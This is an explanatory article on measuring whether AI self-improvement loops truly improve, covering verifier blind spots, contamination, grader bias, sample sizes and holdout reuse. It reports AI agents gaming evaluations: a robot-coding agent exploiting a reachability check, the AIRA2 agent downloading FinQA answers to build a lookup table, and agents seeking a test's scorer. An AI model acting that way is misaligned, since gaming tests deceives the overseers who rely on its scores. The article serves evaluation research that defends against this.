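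The student was Qwen2.5-7B, the verifier was GPT-4o mini, and the held-out set was 300 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. By the verifier's scores, about 3% of the answers the cascade delivered were wrong in every round, but the true error rate ranged from 14% to 32%. In a frozen control, where the student never changed, the true rate stayed near 13%, so the training caused the additional errors.

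The 3% comes from checking the delivered answers a second time with the same verifier. The student's answers among them have already passed once, so only the teacher's replacements have much chance of failing. The figure would therefore look good with almost any student.

Rajput and colleagues go further and claim that no metric inside the loop could reveal the decline. That seems too strong. A worse student makes more errors, and the verifier rejects some of them, so rejections should rise unless β also rises. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and half of wrong ones. If the student's accuracy falls from 75% to 40%, accepted errors rise from 12.5% to 30% of all answers, close to the range in the real run. Rejections double from 16% to 32%. A developer paying for the replacements would probably notice that increase.

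The verifier's blind spot hid the decline but probably didn't cause it. Rajput and colleagues blame the training data, which consisted of the student's hardest questions answered in an unfamiliar style. In some runs, further training broke the student's output format and drove its error rate toward 100%. They tried three teachers, including one from the student's own model family, but the student never improved.

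These results come from one training seed, so another run could follow a different path, but a gap of 11 to 29 points is too wide to come from the choice of seed alone. All three researchers work at the company AltSlate Labs and have published their code and data.

In a separate experiment without training, Rajput and colleagues measured the size of the blind spot, β, keeping GPT-4o mini as the verifier and varying the student. β was 0.12 for a student with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.55 for one with 14 billion, with no clear difference among the three largest students (7, 14 and 32 billion). The researchers think stronger students make subtler mistakes. Because the experiment compared different models instead of following one through training, it does not show that β rises as a loop improves a model. Zhou's frozen-judge test, described earlier, is better evidence that β rises during training,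 though the model's accuracy didn't improve in that test.

On a harder set of problems, a stronger verifier shrank the blind spot, with β falling from 0.42 for GPT-4o mini to about 0.05 for GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, so the cascade would have replaced the answers to nearly half of all questions.

### The error floor

Rajput and colleagues also worked out what should happen in a cascade whose student does improve. Let q₀ be the share of the student's answers that are wrong at the start and β₀ the initial blind-spot rate. The errors fall into two groups:

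- rejected errors, q₀(1 − β₀), which lead to a correction
- accepted errors, q₀β₀, which reach the user and lead to none

If the teacher's replacements are right, and training eventually removes all of the first group but has no effect on the second, the delivered error rate levels off at q₀β₀. With the figures from the invented round of 1,000 mathematics answers, this rate is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, corresponding to the 180 wrong answers that got through.

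Learning to avoid one kind of mistake often helps with others, however. If every point of rejected error that disappears takes γ points of accepted error with it, the final error rate is

q₀β₀ − γ·q₀(1 − β₀)

as long as this is not negative. The verifier's own estimate would stay low throughout, because it counts none of the accepted errors.

The real models in the study could not be used to test the formula because every student got worse, so Rajput and colleagues simulated a small classifier over eight rounds, with 20 random seeds. At the start, q₀ was 0.438 and β₀ was 0.764, which puts the floor at 0.334. A frozen student stayed at the floor. The student that trained on corrections fell to 0.249, and one that also trained on its own accepted answers fell to 0.296.

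Both learning students therefore ended up below the supposed floor, so q₀β₀ is more a reference point than a limit. A γ of about 0.83 fits the first of them, but Rajput and colleagues derived that value from the result. They also acknowledge that accepted errors persist largely because of how the simulation is built, since its verifier misses errors on a fixed set of inputs. A real model's mistakes can move into or out of that set as it learns. The more informative finding is that recycling accepted answers left more errors than training on corrections alone.

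### Accepted changes that never reached the task

A loop can also make real improvements that together don't produce a result. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes the robotics loop that Chen and colleagues cite, in which a coding agent rewrote the software of a simulated kitchen robot. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and later on GPT-6 Astra. Its main task was to have the robot move mustard and mayonnaise from a counter to the top shelf of a fridge, which took about fifteen steps.

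The loop accepted a change only if the new code fixed a recorded failure in a replay and then passed a comparison with the old code on fresh scenes and on another task that the agent never saw. That unseen task served as a gate set. Accepted changes accumulated for 123 rounds over several weeks, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

The loop accepted some changes on little evidence. Where the old code already did as well as possible on the fresh scenes, the required improvement was zero, and the loop accepted about two dozen changes based on replays the agent had already studied. Wang reports that the loop accepted roughly 55 changes in all, so this may be two in five. When Wang reran the scenes where the old and new code had given different results, nearly half of the differences did not reappear.

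The agent also exploited errors in the tests. For much of the run, the evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the base of the robot's arm. The agent learned to park the robot so that the object was on the edge of this sphere, where the arm couldn't grasp it. In hundreds of cases, the object was within a millimetre of the edge.

Other improvements were real but made no difference to the task. In round 118, the loop accepted a better grasp that beat the old one in repeated comparisons on unseen scenes. Five more rounds went by without a single success. Wang explains this with a formula for a task made of successive steps:

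change in task success = (chance of reaching the step) × (gain at the step) × (chance of completing the rest)

If each step of a five-step task succeeds 30% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, the robot completes the task in 0.24% of attempts. Doubling the success rate of the fourth step, to 60%, raises that to only 0.49%. At four attempts per round, that is about one extra success every 100 rounds. The later steps also get little test data, because few attempts reach them. More than half of the fridge attempts in the second half of Wang's run failed at the first step, and almost none reached the fifth.

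In the last twenty rounds, most failures came from choosing the wrong shelf. The agent had tried to define "the top shelf" with geometric rules, and its code had grown to about 3,000 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. One version passed every test in round 36 and worked when deployed, then failed once the robot's programs and viewpoints changed. A different kind of vision model, which Wang tried separately, located the shelf correctly in all four recorded views. The agent never switched to this kind of model on its own. It later installed some at a person's suggestion, but the robot's software never called them.

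The outcome measure was also flawed. The only task with any successes was putting an object in the sink, and in most of those successes the robot dropped the object and it landed there by accident. Anyone judging the loop by completed tasks would have credited it for these accidents.

Wang presents the work as one long experiment, not a controlled study. The agent's underlying model changed partway through, and people repaired the testing software 113 times, so the loop doesn't meet Yang and colleagues' definition of self-improvement, which requires it to run without human correction. The 123 failures are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the simulator kept reusing the same four fridge scenes and the robot's attempts were identical for more than a dozen rounds in a row.

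### Training on almost unfiltered text

In the experiments so far, the filter had at least some information about whether an answer or a change was good. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested self-training with almost no such information. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the open model OLMo-2 each wrote a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text, trained on it, and repeated the process for three rounds. They started each text either from nothing or from a snippet of their original training data, 3 or 64 tokens long.

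There was no internal score to rise, but six outside benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading recorded the results:

| Model | Average score at the start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 59.9 | 58.4 to 59.0 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 65.3 | 63.1 to 63.6 |

The losses are small, and a difference of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise. The decline is convincing because the average fell in every round for both models and all three kinds of starting text.

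Nakamura and colleagues also measured perplexity on the original training data, which is lower when a model predicts that text better. Perplexity usually got worse as well. But for the 13B model starting from nothing, it improved from 9.61 to 9.32 in the first round while the benchmark average fell by 0.8 points, so perplexity alone would have made that round look like progress.

Filtering the generated text by predictability didn't help much. For one round with the 7B model, Nakamura and colleagues generated three times as much text as they needed and compared keeping the third that was most predictable to the model, the least predictable third and the middle third. The middle third gave the best average, 59.9, the same as the model's starting average.

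To check whether the training settings were at fault, they trained the same models on a billion tokens of real text. With a curated collection, the 7B model's average rose to 60.6, compared with 59.7 when it was trained on its own text. The 13B model stayed at 65.3, compared with 64.5. They conclude that the successes reported in other studies probably come from outside knowledge that people build into the process. The results are consistent with this but do not test it, because no run used a more carefully designed process.

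### How early the held-out scores gave warning

| Loop | Internal score | Outcome | First visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting on DAPO | Rose, then jumped | Doubled its accuracy, then collapsed | After 400 to 600 steps |
| Self-judging on school mathematics | Pass rate rose from 72% to 94% | Stalled at about 20% accuracy | Within two rounds |
| Cascade | Steady at about 3% error | Up to 32% error, against 13% in the control | After the first round |
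| Kitchen robot | Accepted changes piled up | No success at the fridge task | From the start |
| OLMo-2 on its own text | None | Lost 0.9 to 2.2 points | After the first round |

The majority-voting run is the only one in the table whose held-out score improved substantially before falling, and the timing of the tests mattered most in this run. Testing only at the beginning and at step 1,200 would have shown the collapse but missed the earlier improvement. The fall had the same general shape as in Gao and colleagues' curves but was more abrupt. Scores on all the test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so the decline was not specific to one of them. The self-reward and the KL divergence jumped as accuracy fell, so someone watching the loop's own logs would also have had a fair chance of noticing the problem.

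Zhou's developer would not have noticed the failure from the pass rate, because it also climbs and levels off in a successful run. For the robot, the outcome score was accurate but not very informative. The success rate started at zero, so it could not fall, and Wang could not use it to identify which step caused the failures. The record of where each attempt first failed was much more useful.

In several cases, the internal score remained a reasonable guide to accuracy. When Zhou applied self-judging to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model was right 89% of the time and the judge's pass rate was about four points lower. Scores also inflated less for a Llama model that judged its own mathematics answers strictly, accepting only 13% of the wrong ones at the start. These models either made few errors or had a judge that caught most of them.

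Wang's loop had one clear success. Early on, the robot kept failing because the condiments were out of its view, and the evaluator misidentified the cause. After people corrected the evaluator, the agent requested software to choose better viewpoints, fixed a bug in it and taught the robot to look around. These failures had disappeared by round 16.

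## Choosing the held-out tasks and their grader

For most of these runs, researchers could use public mathematics problems with known answers, but a developer whose loop writes support replies or reviews contracts usually has to build a set. Even a ready-made set needs checking, since some of the best-known ones turned out to contain leaked or broken tasks. Most of this work has to come before the first round, because anyone who picks the tasks after seeing results can pick ones that make the loop look better than it is.

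### Starting from the claim

A held-out score estimates how well a system performs on some larger population of tasks. To make a usable claim from it, the developer has to specify that population, the two systems being compared, the computing budget for each task and the smallest gain that would matter. For example, the developer might claim that the round-ten model's accuracy on a company's billing questions is at least 3 percentage points higher than the starting model's, when both get one attempt per question and the same length limit. Without the limit, a model could raise its score just by writing more.

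Claims are often broader than the tests behind them. Chen and colleagues found a mismatch between stated and tested scope in 30% of the 90 studies they reviewed, and in 55% of the 22 that a person coded independently. One study, HELIX, refers in its title to the joint evolution of a model and its harness, but its developers never trained an updated model.

After writing down the claim, the developer draws tasks at random from the population it covers and sets them aside. Related tasks should stay together, because training on nine questions about a contract helps with the tenth. If the claim covers new contracts, the developer should draw whole contracts rather than single questions.

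### Tasks that can show losses, gains and narrowing

The headline score comes from the random draw, but it can stay the same when a model loses some abilities and gains others. Only tasks that the starting model solves can reveal a loss. If training has left the model unable to do 2% of the tasks it could reliably do before, a set of 150 such tasks has a 95% chance of containing at least one that it lost (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Tasks that the starting model rarely solves leave the most room for gains. The developer should report both groups separately from the headline score, because mixing them in would change the population that the score describes.

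Sorting tasks by whether the model solves them in a single attempt can create false losses and gains. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks, it solves about 500 on the first try. On a second try it solves only about 250 of those, which looks like a heavy loss although the model hasn't changed. The tasks it failed the first time show an equally large false gain. Sorting tasks by several attempts, then measuring the starting score again with new attempts, corrects this.

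The held-out evaluation can also include tasks of a different kind and a measure of how varied the model's outputs are. Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, showed what accuracy on familiar tasks can miss. They ran up to five rounds of self-training on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, three models from 2023 and 2024, and used an answer key to filter the models' answers. One method fine-tuned the model on its right answers in each round, another applied direct preference optimization to pairs of right and wrong answers, and a third alternated between the two. Accuracy rose on the test questions of all four benchmarks, which covered common sense, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K, for instance, rose 12.3 points to 53.9%.

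They then examined Mistral 7B more closely, sampling 50 answers per problem in each round and measuring how much the answers differed in wording, in meaning and, for school mathematics, in the equations they contained. Variety fell under every training method, among both right and wrong answers. This can be harmless, since a model that has learned a sound method tends to vary its answers less. But if the generator's answers to a problem are nearly all the same, the filter has little to select from in the next round.

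To test a different kind of task, Wu, Li and Liu trained the model on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from MATH, a harder collection with five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell with fine-tuning and with the alternating method. It rose with preference optimization alone, but they argue that this gain came from easier problems at the expense of harder ones. They base this on an increase in *group disparity*, the drop in accuracy from level 1 to level 5 divided by accuracy on level 1. But this measure can grow while the model improves at both levels. If level 1 goes from 40% to 50% and level 5 from 10% to 11%, group disparity rises from 0.75 to 0.78. Reporting accuracy at each level shows whether the model got worse on harder problems.

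Wu, Li and Liu also gave the first-round model up to 64 new attempts at each problem that it had failed and later models had solved. It solved nearly all of them at least once. They conclude that self-training mostly taught the model to pick right answers it could already produce. Their selection of problems partly explains the model's success, because one failed attempt is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, and 64 guesses at a five-option question will almost certainly include the right answer. Still, to claim new abilities, a developer needs tasks that the starting model fails in many attempts, not just one.

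### Checking that the tasks are separate

Held-out tasks can leak into a model through the loop's training data or through the data that went into the starting model. The developer has the loop's data and can search it. A sensible order runs from cheap checks to expensive ones:

- Compare identifiers, such as problem numbers and repository names.
- Put each text into lower case, strip punctuation and spacing, and compare hashes, which are short fingerprints that match when the texts are identical.
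- Look for near-duplicates, meaning texts that share long runs of words or are close in meaning according to an embedding model. Replacing every number with a placeholder first also catches old problems with new figures.

A person then has to read the borderline pairs. The search should cover the generator's outputs as well as the prompts, because a model that writes its own practice problems can reproduce a public one it has memorized.

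The starting model's training data usually can't be inspected, so the safest tasks are ones that nobody had published before the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed how badly older tasks can leak. Given only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote out the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which was newer than the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

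In the same test, the Qwen model completed 42% of the AMC problems, 20% of AIME 2024 and none of AIME 2025. Shafayat and colleagues used those contests for the held-out score when they trained that model by majority voting. Some of the early rise on the older contests may therefore have been recall, though this doesn't cast doubt on the later collapse.

Leaked tasks can inflate the measured gain as well as the starting and final scores. Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by coin flip, and its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose noticeably. A Llama model trained the same way gained little or got worse. They attribute the difference to leaked answers that training made easier for Qwen to retrieve.

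The untrained Qwen model also did far worse with its official chat template, a fixed wrapper of text around the question, than without it. Much of the apparent gain came from the model getting used to this format, which only brought it back to the score it could already reach without the template. A developer should therefore test the starting model with several prompt formats and use its best score as the baseline.

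To get tasks that could not have leaked, Wu, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps. On the 5- and 10-step problems, training with correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced slight and unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance. This supports their explanation, but they had also switched from competition problems to arithmetic and from a right-or-wrong reward to one that gave partial credit, so leakage was not the only thing that changed. Generated tasks solve the leakage problem, but they usually cover only a small part of the work that the claim is about.

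### A grader that makes different mistakes

Clean tasks still give a false result if the grader has the same weaknesses as the filter. Chen and colleagues derive the size of the error. Let u be a system's true performance and b the filter's systematic bias, meaning the amount by which it overrates that system on average. The filter's score is then u + b, plus random error. Suppose the held-out grader shares a fraction λ of this bias. Its score is u + λb, plus random error that averages zero. Subtracting the starting system's score from the final system's gives, on average,

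measured gain = true gain + λ × (growth in b)

When λ = 0, the grader's errors are unrelated to the filter's, and the measured gain is right on average. When λ = 1, the developer in effect uses the filter again as the grader. A grader that is too generous by the same 10 points in every round still measures the gain correctly, because a constant bias cancels out. A bias that grows during the loop distorts the measured gain.

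For a pass-or-fail filter, b is the pass rate minus the accuracy. In the school mathematics loop of *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, b grew from about 51 to 74 points while accuracy fell by less than one point. A held-out grader with λ = 0.5 would have shown a gain of about 11 points for a model that had not improved.

Choosing a judge from a different model family does not guarantee a low λ. In that loop, the Qwen judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 25 points. Acceptance also rose from 48% to 57% with a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% with a Gemma judge. Dividing these rises by the Qwen judge's gives a λ of roughly 0.4 for Llama and 0.6 for Gemma, if the samples are comparable. A panel of judges doesn't solve the problem either. After the first round, judges from all three families newly accepted 255 answers, and for 117 of those, none had accepted the model's answer before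 training.

The developer can only estimate λ by comparing the grader with a reference whose errors are unrelated to b. The main candidates for the grader, the reference or both are these:

**Executable checks** run the output, for example by putting a program through tests. Style and confidence don't affect the result, so these checks share few of a judge's biases, but they can share many errors with a filter that also consists of tests if the same person or model wrote both. SpecForge, one of the systems that Chen and colleagues reviewed, uses model-written tests to guide its search and separate hidden tests to measure the result. In mathematics, a computer can check a whole proof written in the language Lean. The research organization Epoch AI points out that such a check is only as good as the formal statement of the problem. AI wrote 18 of the statements in its set of 68 open problems,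 and Epoch AI warns that these may contain errors. Requiring automatic checks also limits the choice of tasks. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that its collection of open problems leans toward those whose solution is a concrete object or an algorithm.

**Fixed answer keys** are inexpensive and keep grading consistent across rounds. They don't measure the reasoning behind an answer, and they can contain errors.

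**Expert panels** can grade almost anything, but they are slow and expensive. The same polish that fools a judge may also sway experts, so λ may not be zero for them. The developer should have several experts grade the same outputs independently and report how often they agree.

**A judge from another family** can grade thousands of open-ended outputs cheaply, but the developer doesn't know its λ until somebody measures it.

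In the census by Chen and colleagues, 57 of the 65 studies in fields with checkable answers relied on execution or reference labels. Among the 25 studies that included open-ended work, 15 mixed several kinds of grader, four used only a model judge and one used only human raters. The other five had no evaluation beyond the development tasks.

### Work with no answer key

A program can often check parts of open-ended work, such as whether a research summary's citations exist and its sums add up. These checks cover only part of the claim, but they can expose a grader's bias. In MASS, another system in the census, a single model acted as agent, evaluator and optimizer. Scores from model judges rose, while results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat. One of the two outside judges had also written the synthetic tasks.

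For the rest, a judge can grade every output while experts grade a random sample without knowing which model wrote each one. The developer uses the experts' grades to correct the judge's scores. Suppose the judge's scores show a gain of 8 points. On a sample of 200 outputs from each model, its scores are 5 points higher than the experts' for the starting model and 11 points higher for the final model. The judge's bias has grown by 6 points, so the corrected gain is 2 points.

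This correction requires expert grades for both models. Agreement measured only before training cannot show how the bias has grown, so Chen and colleagues ask for evidence of agreement on outputs produced after optimization. If the judge and the experts disagree on a fifth of the outputs, the correction alone has a standard error of about 4 points with this sample, far too large to distinguish a gain of 2 points from zero. Halving the error takes four times as many expert grades. A developer who can't collect that many can still report that the judge rates the new model higher, but can't conclude from this that the model is better.

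### How many tasks

Suppose the starting model solves 60% of tasks and the developer wants to detect a gain of 3 points. The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. This requires the gain to be at least 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for 80% power), so the standard error can be at most 3/2.8, or 1.07 points.

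If each model takes its own random sample of n tasks, with one attempt per task, a result of 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. (At 63% accuracy the variance is 0.233, which hardly matters.) The variance of the difference between the two averages is 2 × 0.24/n, so

n = 2.8² × 0.48 / 0.03² ≈ 4,200 tasks per model

Giving both models the same tasks takes far fewer. Tasks that both solve or both fail now cancel out, and only the disagreements matter. Suppose the models disagree on 15% of tasks, with the new one right on 9% and the old one right on 6%. The difference on each task is +1, −1 or 0, with an average of 0.03 and a variance of 0.15 − 0.03² = 0.149. Then

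n = 2.8² × 0.149 / 0.03² ≈ 1,300 tasks

Sharing tasks between the two models reduces the number needed by an amount that depends on how often the models disagree. If they disagree on 30% of tasks, the developer needs about 2,600. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on 47%, and sharing tasks would make almost no difference to the number needed. Successive versions of one model usually have much in common, but a short pilot on development tasks estimates the disagreement better than a guess.

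The required number grows with the inverse square of the gain:

| Gain to detect | Different tasks for each model | Same tasks, 15% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 37,700 per model | 11,800 |
| 3 points | 4,200 per model | 1,300 |
| 5 points | 1,500 per model | 460 |
| 10 points | 380 per model | 110 |

At 15% disagreement, MATH-500's 500 problems are enough to detect a gain of about 5 points. One year's AIME has only 30 problems, which with one attempt each are too few to reliably detect even a 15-point gain. The sample size requirement also applies separately to each group of tasks, so the 200 hardest tasks in a set of 1,300 are too few to detect a 3-point gain on those tasks, even though the full set is large enough to detect a 3-point gain overall.

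### Auditing the answer key

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs that many developers have used to measure coding models. For each bug, a model writes a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. In 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to select the 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

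The tests in 35.5% of the audited tasks were too narrow. One task asked for a new feature, and its tests required a function called get_annotation. The instructions never mentioned that name, so correct solutions that used a different one failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three faults.

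The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were unusually hard. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full set, so a capable programmer who had never seen the hidden tests might score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tasks may account for most of the apparent room for improvement.

A model can still pass such tasks if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a setting that the instructions didn't ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning which software version had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks over as many as 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or details of the task's text for at least some tasks. If a task set has unfair requirements and models have seen its tasks or fixes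 in training, a rising score can mean better recall of those requirements.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, had similar trouble. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the June correction, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

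Random errors mostly make a test less sensitive. If no answer can pass on 20% of the tasks, a true gain of 3 points is measured as 2.4, and the number of shared tasks needed to detect it rises from 1,300 to about 1,600. Errors that favor one kind of answer can do more harm. For example, an answer key written with help from the filter's own model may contain that model's mistakes, which brings λ back above zero.

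A developer can catch many faults before the first round by checking that each reference solution passes its own grader and that an empty answer fails. Both checks should run on the machines that will be used for the evaluation, because some tests fail for reasons unrelated to the answer. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI uses only the 484 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure.

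People should then check a random sample of graded outputs, including both passes and failures, without knowing which model produced them. An audit of failed tasks, like OpenAI's, can find tests that reject good work, but it is poorly suited to finding tests that accept bad work. Accepting bad work is the more dangerous fault when a loop has been learning to get past a filter. If 100 randomly chosen verdicts contain no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 3%. If someone finds an error after the loop has started, the developer should correct the key and rescore the saved outputs from every round, so that all the scores use the same key.

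## Keeping the held-out tasks out of the loop

Even a well-chosen and carefully checked set of held-out tasks becomes less reliable the more it is used. Whenever a developer or an agent makes a decision after seeing a held-out score, the decision brings some information about those tasks into the loop. After enough decisions, the system may perform better on those tasks than on similar ones, even though it never trained on them.

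### Leaks that involve no training

Probably the most common leak is choosing the best checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, any two of them get different results on 15% of tasks, and the developer scores all 20 on the same 500 tasks. On average, the top score will be about 2.3 points too high. (The part of each score's random error that the checkpoints don't share has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and the highest of 20 draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean.)

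Tuning a learning rate or a filter's threshold against the set has the same effect. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) also lists deciding when to stop and any choice an analyst makes after looking at results. Rewriting a prompt can leak much more about the set. Someone who reads 30 held-out failures and adds a line to the prompt for each has copied some of the answers into the system.

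An agent can work out the answers from exact scores. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it can change one answer, resubmit and see whether its score goes up or down, so about 1,000 submissions reveal the answers to 1,000 questions. An agent that simply keeps whatever changes raise its score also drifts toward the answers to those questions, but more slowly.

Agents with access to files or the web can look for the answers or the scorer instead of guessing. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent built at Meta and its results on AIRS-Bench, a suite of 20 machine-learning tasks. The agent beat the best recorded result on 11 of them, but when the researchers read its code, they found problems with five of the 11. On FinQA, a question-answering task, the agent had, without being told to cheat, downloaded the dataset's public repository, extracted the answers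 and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0; the previous best was 0.78. In August 2026, the evaluation organization METR also reported that OpenAI agents had sought out the scorer of a test they were taking.

Running the evaluation can also leak tasks. Many systems save every conversation, including those in which the model answers the held-out questions. If the loop draws its training data or the agent's memory from those records, the questions and the model's answers enter the next round.

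### Taking the scoring away from the agent

AIRA2 includes a protocol, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, that closes several of these routes. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested it on MLE-bench-30, a set of 30 past competitions from Kaggle, where entrants build prediction models and a leaderboard ranks them on hidden test data. Eight agents work in parallel for up to 72 hours. Each agent changes an existing solution or combines two, and a coordinating program stores the solutions and their scores.

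In earlier systems of this kind, agents computed their own scores on data splits they chose themselves. Test performance peaked early and then fell, which researchers put down to overfitting. AIRA2's developers instead split the labelled data at random before the search begins, and they use the same split in every run:

- 80% is for training, and the agents see its labels.
- 10% is for search. The agents see their scores on it but not the labels.
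- 10% is for choosing the final solution once the search has ended. Neither the agents nor the search procedure uses it before then.

When an agent submits a solution, the coordinating program scores it in a separate container, a software environment that the agent cannot reach. The competition's own test data serves as a sealed set. The search portion works like a development set with hidden answers, and the selection portion is closest to a gate set.

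Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured performance by percentile rank, the agent's position on the human leaderboard, where 100 is first place. They report that removing the protocol cost 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours. The averages in their table of results imply slightly larger losses, of 15.0 and 19.7 points:

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
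| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Each average has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap was already 16.5 points after three hours, so most of it can't come from reusing the same tasks over a long search.

Removing the protocol changed three things at once: who computed the score, whether the split stayed fixed, and whether the final choice used separate data. Only the separate data guards against overfitting to the search portion. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues instead chose the final solution by its score on the search portion, test performance was almost the same and kept improving for all 72 hours. They conclude that the "overfitting" in earlier work was mostly evaluation noise, because the search favored solutions whose scores were inflated by lucky splits or faulty scoring code.

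In their example of faulty scoring code, an agent's program stored the correct labels as text but listed them as numbers in its call to the scoring function. The function found no matches and returned a perfect loss of 0.0, whatever the predictions were. A search that relies on self-reported scores would keep that solution as its best indefinitely.

I find the conclusion convincing for searches of this size, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that real overfitting may appear as agents get more computing power. The protocol is also limited, since hiding the labels on the developer's machine could not prevent the FinQA lookup table when the answers were on the web.

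### Answering questions without giving the set away

A fixed, hidden set still releases some information each time it returns a score. Statisticians have designed procedures that release less, so that people can keep using the same set. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues works as follows:

1. The developer submits a system, and the procedure computes its average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
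2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, with a little random noise added, the procedure returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added and takes one off a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, for example, if a system scores 72% in training and 70% on the holdout set, the developer gets the answer 72% and learns only that the two scores are close. If the scores are instead 85% and 70%, the developer gets an answer near 70%, and the budget shrinks by one. In a self-improvement loop, the development score could replace the training score, since the proof works with any initial estimate.

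Until the budget runs out, every answer is guaranteed, with high probability, to be within a chosen tolerance of the true value, however the developer picked the questions. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of them uncover overfitting.

Dwork and colleagues showed the danger with random data. They gave an analyst 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 variables and a label unrelated to them, so no classifier could truly beat 50%. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of the strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets. Checking one variable against the holdout set does almost no harm, but the analyst checked thousands. With the reusable holdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout set, and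 reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, the size of the threshold. When 20 of the variables were related to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

However, the formal guarantee requires far too many holdout tasks for most loops. For 100 questions, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of ten, the theorem requires about 55 million. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use, and their experiment used much looser settings than the proof allows.

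Their paper also contains a simpler argument. Suppose a developer has learned only k yes-or-no answers from the holdout set. Those answers can form at most 2ᵏ sequences, and for any fixed sequence, the system the developer would build next doesn't depend on the holdout set. So if a test has probability q of misleading on a system independent of the holdout set, it has probability at most 2ᵏ × q of misleading here. After ten answers, a one-in-a-million risk grows to at most about one in a thousand. Giving the developer fewer and shorter answers keeps the risk down.

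*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies a similar idea to competition leaderboards. The leaderboard shows the best score so far and changes only when a new submission beats that score by a set margin. The new score is then rounded. If the margin and the rounding are both one point and the leaderboard shows 70%, a submission scoring 70.6% leaves it at 70%, while one scoring 71.4% moves it to 71%. An entrant therefore learns nothing from small changes in either direction.

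The Ladder's guarantee is narrower than the reusable holdout's. It keeps the displayed score close to the true performance of the best submission so far, but it doesn't estimate how good the others are. That is enough for a loop that uses the score only to check whether its current system is improving. Blum and Hardt report that the Ladder withstood practical attacks and remained useful on real submissions from a Kaggle competition.

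According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), keeping the error below ε takes about M/ε³ tasks, ignoring logarithmic factors, where M is the number of accounts an entrant controls. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many tasks, compared with four times for a set used once. A loop with ten agents, each receiving its own feedback, resembles an entrant with ten accounts, so the agents should probably share one record of the best score.

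### REUSE: returning only the decision

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a procedure for deciding which candidates to promote in a self-improvement loop. In each round, the agent proposes K candidates and can use development data without restriction. REUSE compares each candidate with the current system on a fixed gate set. The agent learns only which candidate was promoted, if any. The procedure is meant to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the entire run is a true improvement.

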